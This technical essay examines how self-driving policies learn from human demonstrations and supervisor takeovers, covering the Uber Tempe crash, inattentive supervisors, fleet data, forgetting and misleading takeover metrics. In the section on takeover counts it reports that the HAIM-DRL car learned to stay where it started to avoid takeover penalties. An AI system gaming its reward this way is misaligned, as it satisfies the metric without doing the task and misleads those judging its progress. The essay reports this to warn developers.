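- About five months earlier, Uber had replaced its two-person crews with a single operator, who also had to label events on a tablet.
- Supervisors rarely checked the video from the camera facing the operator. Checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had already identified 18 operators breaking the phone rules.
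- Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system drove. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. The four-hour limit is still six times as long as the drives in which Greenlee and colleagues measured a steep decline. Developers can have the two people swap seats more often, though these studies don't establish how often is enough.

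### Silence when nobody was looking

Inattention also corrupts training data. Expert Intervention Learning and Ren and colleagues' method both rely on driving that the supervisor did not interrupt, which is sensible if the supervisor was watching. But the Tempe operator looked at her phone for 26.5 seconds, and in that time a log recording ten steps a second would have gained 265 steps of apparently approved driving that nobody had judged.

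Suppose someone had applied Expert Intervention Learning to the crash log, with the operator's last-moment steering as the takeover and a window of 15 steps. The method would count the 1.5 seconds before the takeover as bad driving but the preceding four seconds as good, even though the car was tracking a person crossing its path and did not slow down. A six-second window like Ren and colleagues' would include those four seconds. No window helps with a near miss that the supervisor never notices, because there is no takeover to count back from.

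Inattention can have a large effect on the labels. Suppose a supervisor catches 95% of errors while watching and none while looking away, and that each error is over before they look up. Then 5% of errors are labelled as good if they watch all the time, and 37% if they look away 34% of the time, as in Tempe.

Driving data won't show whether the supervisor is paying attention. A tired person driving manually tends to wander in the lane and vary their speed, but *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017) points out that these signs don't reveal inattention in an automated car. The developer therefore needs a camera facing the supervisor, and can use its record to mark driving the supervisor didn't watch as unlabelled instead of good. This still misses a supervisor who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

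### What an hour of supervision yields

Even a perfectly attentive supervisor does very little driving. The table assumes an average speed of 30 km/h and five-second corrections.

| Distance per takeover | Takeovers per hour | Human driving per supervised hour | Watching per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 3 | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 100 km | 0.3 | 1.5 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1,000 km | 0.03 | 0.15 seconds | 33 hours 20 minutes |

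An hour of demonstration yields 3,600 seconds of human driving. That is 240 times as much as an hour of supervision yields at one takeover per 10 km, and 24,000 times as much at one per 1,000 km. At the lower rate, a supervisor working eight-hour shifts would wait more than four shifts for each takeover, and complacency becomes more likely as takeovers become rarer.

The real yield may be even lower, since some takeovers are for exits, errands or parking. It is also hard to forecast. In *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable*, Jacobs quotes a former Tesla worker who said the rate of interventions went "up and down like the stock market" with software updates.

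Choosing harder routes reduces the time a supervisor spends watching per takeover. If a policy needs one takeover per 1,000 km overall but one per 50 km around certain junctions, sending the car to those junctions cuts that time from about 33 hours to 1 hour 40 minutes, assuming an average speed of 30 km/h. Even with a machine gate, the supervisor would still have to watch on a public road.

### When a rare correction is worth the wait

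Seconds of human driving are a poor measure of value, because most demonstrated seconds are routine, while a correction responds to the current policy's own mistake. To justify its cost, a correction has to be worth more than the demonstrations the same money would buy:

$$v>\frac{c_s}{c_d}\cdot\frac{D}{s}$$

Here $v$ is the value of one correction, measured in hours of demonstration. $D$ is the distance per takeover and $s$ is the average speed, so $D/s$ is the watching time per takeover. The costs of an hour of supervision and an hour of demonstration are $c_s$ and $c_d$. If these costs are equal, a correction must be worth at least 20 minutes of demonstration at one takeover per 10 km, and at least 33 hours at one per 1,000 km. A second person in the supervised car could nearly double these thresholds.

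Existing results suggest that corrections can clear the lower threshold. Naumann and colleagues estimate that cutting their policy's open-loop error by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of demonstration. A car supervised for 4,000 hours at 30 km/h would cover 120,000 km. At one takeover per 10 km, that distance would yield 12,000 takeovers, slightly more than Ren and colleagues used to improve their deployed policy. At one per 1,000 km, it would yield only 120.

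This comparison is rough because it sets open-loop error for one company's policy against closed-loop success for another's, in scenes that all came from takeovers. Untargeted demonstrations are also a weak baseline, since Zheng and colleagues gained much from a few hours of well-chosen ones.

A convincing test would start with one policy and spend the same number of paid hours, including watching and reviewing, on each of three datasets: ordinary demonstrations, demonstrations of known weak spots, and supervised driving. The developer would retrain a copy of the policy on each dataset, then compare the copies in closed-loop tests that include scenes found in none of the datasets. The test would need repeating as takeovers became rarer, because each correction would then take more hours of watching, and a correction that is more useful than 20 minutes of demonstration may be less useful than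 33 hours of it. Many published comparisons, including those by Kelly and colleagues and by Mandlekar and colleagues, don't count the time spent watching.

### The costs and risks of demonstration

The yield calculation for demonstrations leaves out the money spent on storage and uneventful hours, as well as the fatigue of the people driving. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* distinguishes an early loss of attention, caused by the low demands of automation, from a later one that follows prolonged driving at any level of automation. *Mind the road* (2025) cites an estimate that driver fatigue contributes to about 100,000 crashes and 1,550 deaths a year in the United States. A programme as large as Waymo's, with 447,000 hours of driving, also exposes its drivers and everyone around them to the ordinary risks of traffic.

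| | Demonstration | Paid supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the car | One driver | One or two people |
| Main danger | The driver's own mistakes | A system error that the supervisor misses |
| Effect of inattention on the data | Poor human driving becomes an example to copy | System errors count as approved driving |
| Can the driving log reveal it? | Often, from lane position and speed | No; it takes a camera facing the supervisor |
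| How do the policy's own mistakes get into the data? | They don't | The policy makes them on the road |

Demonstration has one clear safety advantage: it doesn't require an unfinished policy to control a car in traffic. But this only postpones the risk, because someone eventually has to supervise the policy on the road, whether or not the developer trains on the takeovers.

### Moving the watching to customers

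In customer fleets, the owners supervise the cars, and the developer doesn't pay for their time. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive themselves for an hour a day at 30 km/h, with one takeover per 1,000 km. The fleet would produce 3,000 takeovers a day from 100,000 hours of supervision. This would take the owners little extra time because they would have spent those hours in the car anyway.

A carmaker can also record owners driving manually, so a fleet makes demonstrations easier to collect too. The advantage of a takeover is that it marks which minute of driving to upload.

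The arrangement also moves part of the risk to the owners and to other road users, who never agreed to take part. If 1% of those 3,000 takeovers prevented a crash, owners would be preventing 30 crashes a day. If they missed one such case for every 100 they caught, there would be a crash roughly every three days. These figures are invented, and people also crash when driving manually. But the number of missed errors grows with the fleet, as the number of corrections does, and owners don't have a trained colleague in the next seat.

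Jacobs notes that owners also often switch the system off in more difficult situations, so the fleet provides the least evidence about those situations, even though the policy may need it most there.

In May 2026, Reuters published interviews with nine former Tesla data labellers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. They described how much paid work remains after owners have supervised their cars. Hundreds of workers in Utah review clips from cars using Full Self-Driving, annotate good and bad driving, and pass problems on to engineers. A team in Palo Alto, informally called the "trauma team", reviewed near misses with pedestrians. Two former employees recalled clips in which drivers took over at the last second after the system had failed to recognise people in crosswalks.

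Reuters did not see the videos, and labellers see only the clips they are assigned, so these accounts can't show how often such failures happen. But they suggest that some owners' corrections come dangerously late, and that Tesla needs people to sort through the corrections.

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. The company says on its website that the current features require active driver supervision and do not make the car autonomous, a disclaimer it has often cited when sued over serious accidents. Its executives have also claimed that the system is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters found that one mismatched comparison had inflated that claim threefold, because Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with federal figures for all crashes that needed a tow truck.

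Elon Musk's statements about supervision have been less strict than the website's. He told shareholders in November 2025, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive." Tesla had not allowed it by the time of the Reuters report. If it did, a texting owner's failure to take over would not indicate approval, and the developer would have to exclude that driving from any method that treats the absence of a takeover as a sign of good driving.

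Other paid work doesn't depend on takeovers. According to Jacobs, teams spent weeks before the launch of Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin collecting video of specific routes and labelling lane markings, kerbs and traffic signals by hand. Four former employees told Reuters that such preparation would be impossible on a broad scale.

Reviewing takeovers is more manageable. At five minutes each, the 3,000 daily takeovers in the example would take 250 hours to review, which is an eight-hour day's work for about 31 people. That is a small fraction of the 100,000 hours the owners spend watching, which explains why a developer would accept noisier labels from a fleet.

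## Dividing effort between the two and judging the result

As the policy improves, takeovers become rarer and people must watch for longer to collect each correction, so the best split of effort between demonstration and supervision changes. Developers have little direct evidence for choosing that split because few studies compare the two at equal human effort.

### What equal-effort comparisons have found

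Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, had four people teach a simulated drone to land on a small pad on top of a ground vehicle. A landing succeeded if the drone came down within half a metre of the pad's centre. Each person taught it in three ways:

- by flying every attempt themselves;
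- by supervising every attempt and taking over when necessary, starting with an untrained network;
- by flying the first half of the attempts and supervising the second half.

They repeated this with budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 20 attempts. An attempt counted the same whether the person flew all of it or mostly watched.

With 20 attempts, demonstrations followed by supervision led to successful landings 90.25% of the time, compared with 76.25% for demonstrations alone. With eight attempts, the figures were 74.75% and 54%. Supervision alone did worst, since the untrained network's behaviour was close to random. With 20 attempts, the combination also used about 1,575 recorded human actions, or two and a half minutes of control, 38% less than demonstrations alone.

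This supports starting with demonstrations and then switching to supervision, but the task was very different from road driving. The drone had no traffic to avoid, and the network received the pad's position as numbers. The sample was also small, with four participants, and at eight attempts, each success rate had a standard error of about nine percentage points.

The drone also needed far more correcting than a car on the road would. If all attempts lasted equally long, participants were in control for roughly a quarter of each supervised attempt. A car supervisor who takes over for five seconds every 10 km is in control about 0.4% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a policy that still errs on most attempts than about one already on the road. Goecks and colleagues tried only an even split and left open when it is best to switch.

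The driving comparisons described so far don't settle the matter, because none of them holds drivers' paid hours equal.

A developer can instead run the equal-hours test from the previous section in each round. Suppose 100 paid hours of supervision add 20 successes on a fixed set of 1,000 closed-loop scenes, while 100 hours of targeted demonstrations add 12. Supervision is then the better use of the next 100 hours. If takeovers later become rarer, and the gain drops to 6 for supervision and 10 for demonstrations, the hours should move back to demonstrations. Differences this small may be due to chance, so the developer should repeat the training before reassigning many people.

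### Forgetting

Training on new data can also make the policy worse at situations it already handled well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, training on corrections for parked vans changes parameters that the policy also uses on an empty road, and if the new data contains no empty roads, nothing counteracts the change.

The usual remedy is to mix new data with old, which is why Gao and colleagues limited takeover data to 20% of their training examples. They collected only about 50,000 takeover-related samples per round, compared with 3.1 million original frames, so in the first round each new sample still had about 15 times the weight of an old one on average. They tried several shares, and the driving was worst when they trained on takeover data alone.

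The best share will depend on how varied the corrections are. Human corrections are also noisier than those from the program Gao and colleagues used, so the best share may be below 20%.

Forgetting also happens when the new data consists of good demonstrations. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which work from the positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images. They updated each planner on seven groups of recorded expert driving, one after another, and tested it before and after the updates in 56 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each.

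The comparison covered four ways of updating the planner. The first retrained all its parameters. The other three left the original network unchanged and trained small added modules. One of these had no protection against forgetting. Another used replay, mixing in 512 stored examples from each group the planner had finished. The last restricted updates to try to avoid changing how the modules handled earlier groups. The table shows closed-loop scores, where 1 is the best possible.

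| Update | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner | Diffusion Planner, groups in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting planner) | 0.528 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| All parameters | 0.258 | 0.538 | 0.679 |
| Added modules | 0.378 | 0.318 | 0.776 |
| Added modules with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 | 0.786 |
| Added modules with restricted updates | 0.406 | 0.832 | 0.821 |

Replay helped Diffusion Planner greatly in the first order but hardly at all in the reverse order. The difference came mainly from one group, labelled "stationary". When the planner trained on this group last, without replay, its score fell by 0.468 in that update. Later updates restored most of the lost score when the group came earlier. The planner may have learned to stand still, but the cause is unclear because the labels describe the groups' contents poorly.

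Li and colleagues stored no examples from the planner's original training, so replay could not protect the planner from the first group. A developer should therefore keep a varied sample of the original demonstrations and use it from the first update, as Gao and colleagues did.

Even the small gains in the table disappeared in a larger test of 630 scenes. Diffusion Planner scored 0.851 before any update, but only 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with restricted updates. Training on all seven groups together, in shuffled order, prevented much of this forgetting, but the resulting planners still did not beat the starting ones.

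The training method may have contributed to these poor results. Unlike Diffusion Planner's original developers, the team did not average the network's parameters over the course of training. But in 2023, *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* had already warned that more training data does not always improve a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning.

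### Simulators in place of takeovers

A policy can also learn from its own mistakes in a simulator, where nobody has to watch it. In 2025, comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, described training a policy in a learned simulator, a network that predicts what the car's cameras would capture next. RAD, also from 2025, reconstructs recorded scenes in three dimensions and trains the policy in them by reinforcement learning. World Engine, from June 2026, uses fleet logs to generate dangerous encounters with other road users. Ren and colleagues write that World Engine's developers reported improvements in on-road tests, which are stronger evidence than a better score in the simulator used for training.

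Simulation can also produce more training data from each takeover. *DTCCL* (2025) does this for a planner for autonomous buses. After each disengagement, software creates safe and unsafe variants of the scene by changing what the surrounding road users do, while keeping the bus on its route. The planner then trains to tell the two apart. On urban bus routes, its overall planning performance was 48.6% better than with direct retraining. The updates run without human supervision, but they still start from a disengagement.

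In the parked van example, a simulator could vary the van's position, the width of the street and the timing of oncoming cars. This could provide most of the recovery practice that would otherwise require supervised driving.

People are still needed for other parts of the work. A simulator built from logs is of little use for situations that no car has recorded, such as an unfamiliar type of roadworks. Someone also has to decide what counts as good driving. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, using fixed rules to choose better paths led to success in 75.1% of scenes, compared with 81.6% when using a scorer trained on human driving and takeovers. The policy also still needs supervised tests on the road, because simulated road users may make room for the car when real ones wouldn't.

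Hours saved by a simulator can therefore go into finding new situations and checking the result, where they are harder to replace.

### What a takeover count hides

The number of takeovers is a tempting measure of progress because every supervised drive produces one. In their simulator tests of DAVE-2, Bojarski and colleagues turned it into an autonomy score by charging six seconds for each intervention:

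$$\text{autonomy}=\left(1-\frac{6n}{T}\right)\times 100\%$$

Here $n$ is the number of interventions and $T$ is the length of the drive in seconds. Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%, which sounds good even though the car needs help once a minute. One intervention every 100 minutes gives 99.9%. The formula also subtracts the same six seconds for a slight drift as for an imminent collision.

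Driving easier routes lowers the takeover rate even if the policy hasn't changed. Suppose a policy needs one takeover per 100 km in the city and one per 1,000 km on motorways. If half of its driving is in the city, it needs 5.5 takeovers per 1,000 km. If the developer cuts the city share to 10%, the figure falls to 1.9. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting each type of road separately or by repeating the same routes.

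Supervisors also differ in how cautious they are. If a policy makes 20 doubtful moves in 1,000 km, a nervous supervisor may take over for 15 of them and a relaxed one for 5. A supervisor looking at a phone may take over for none, and the car then appears to drive perfectly. Since people tend to relax as a system gets better, the number of takeovers can fall faster than the number of errors.

To limit this effect, a developer can assign supervisors to the old and new versions at random, without telling them which one they have. Reviewers can also check a random sample of drives without takeovers to estimate how many errors the supervisors missed.

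The takeover count becomes even less reliable when it is the target. In HAIM-DRL, the car learned to stay where it started when each takeover carried a constant penalty. A company can get a milder version of this result, without intending to mislead, by avoiding difficult junctions or encouraging supervisors to wait longer before taking over. Developers should therefore report takeovers alongside route completion, journey time and near misses.

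Even when takeovers are counted honestly, comparing two versions of a system takes a lot of driving. Suppose the old version needs one takeover per 1,000 km and the new one needs half as many. If takeovers occur independently, the developer needs roughly 46,000 km with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 30 km/h, that is about 1,500 hours per version.

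Official figures have similar weaknesses. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements annually. These included failures of the technology and cases where the test driver had to take over immediately for safety, but not takeovers to stop at a bakery. Because companies judged for themselves which takeovers qualified, and drove on different roads, the reports were a poor basis for ranking them. California adopted new rules in April 2026, so anyone comparing years should first check which definition applied.

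### Testing an update against the policy already on the road

Before releasing an update, the developer needs to know whether it drives better than the version it would replace. Studies of forgetting usually make a different comparison, between a policy's later performance and its performance just after it learned each task. Across Li and colleagues' 12 PlanTF runs, that comparison showed no detectable closed-loop forgetting. But the updated planners drove clearly worse than the starting planner, because most of the damage had occurred while they were learning each group.

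Some of these updates would have passed an open-loop test. The final planner scored worse than the starting one in closed-loop tests in all 12 runs, but it had a lower open-loop error in 6 of them. Open-loop error did reveal the worst collapses of Diffusion Planner, so it is useful as a quick first check, but it shouldn't be the basis for deciding whether to release a planner.

An average score can also hide new failures. Over the 12 PlanTF runs, planners failed 146 times in scenes that the starting planner had passed, and passed 56 times in scenes that it had failed. The developer should compare results scene by scene and look at each new failure. Some changes will be due to chance, since pairs of training runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. Repeating the same update with different seeds shows how much variation to expect.

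The test set also has to be large enough. With 56 scenes, Li and colleagues could not reliably detect changes in the closed-loop score smaller than about 0.14 to 0.17. They estimate that detecting a gain of 0.05 would take 63 to 90 scenes in each of the seven groups, or about 440 to 630 in total. Some scenes should come from a type of driving that the update doesn't cover. The team set aside a high-speed group, and Diffusion Planner's open-loop error on it rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres even with replay. A change in how the team handled the network's parameters may explain part of this.

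A policy should not have to drive exactly like its supervisor to count as successful. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes real-world tests over nine cycles of driving and retraining. When another vehicle cut in from the side, the expert usually stopped abruptly, but the policy gradually learned to pass behind the vehicle. Scoring the policy by how closely it matched the expert would have counted this improvement as an error.

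For each common failure, the table lists the data or training signal most likely to help and a test that would show whether it did. Every test should include the version already on the road for comparison.

| Observed failure | What to collect or change | Test that would show success |
|---|---|---|
| The policy fails in one type of scene, even from a normal start | Targeted demonstrations of that scene | Closed-loop runs through similar scenes in new places |
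| It passes the van from the lane centre but hits it from a displaced start | Corrections, or synthetic recovery examples | Pairs of disturbed and undisturbed starts |
| It recovers well but keeps getting into the same trouble | Labels that mark the pre-takeover window as bad, or a takeover penalty | Fewer dangerous approaches, including those it recovers from |
| It reacts correctly but too late | Corrections moved earlier, or warnings before the takeover | Earlier braking and a longer time to collision in rebuilt scenes |
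| It stops correctly but doesn't pull away | More examples of starting, and takeovers when the car is stuck | Starts from rest with a clear road and a green light |
| It avoids takeovers by parking or skipping hard turns | A reward for progress, and a penalty scaled to the disagreement with the human | Completion of fixed routes within a time limit |
| It follows too closely, as the recorded drivers do | An explicit penalty for short gaps | Measured following distance |
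| It handles the new scenes but drives worse elsewhere | A larger share of original demonstrations in the training mix | Scene-by-scene results on ordinary driving |
| Takeovers fall but near misses don't | Closer monitoring of supervisors, and review of drives without takeovers | Near misses per kilometre on the same routes |
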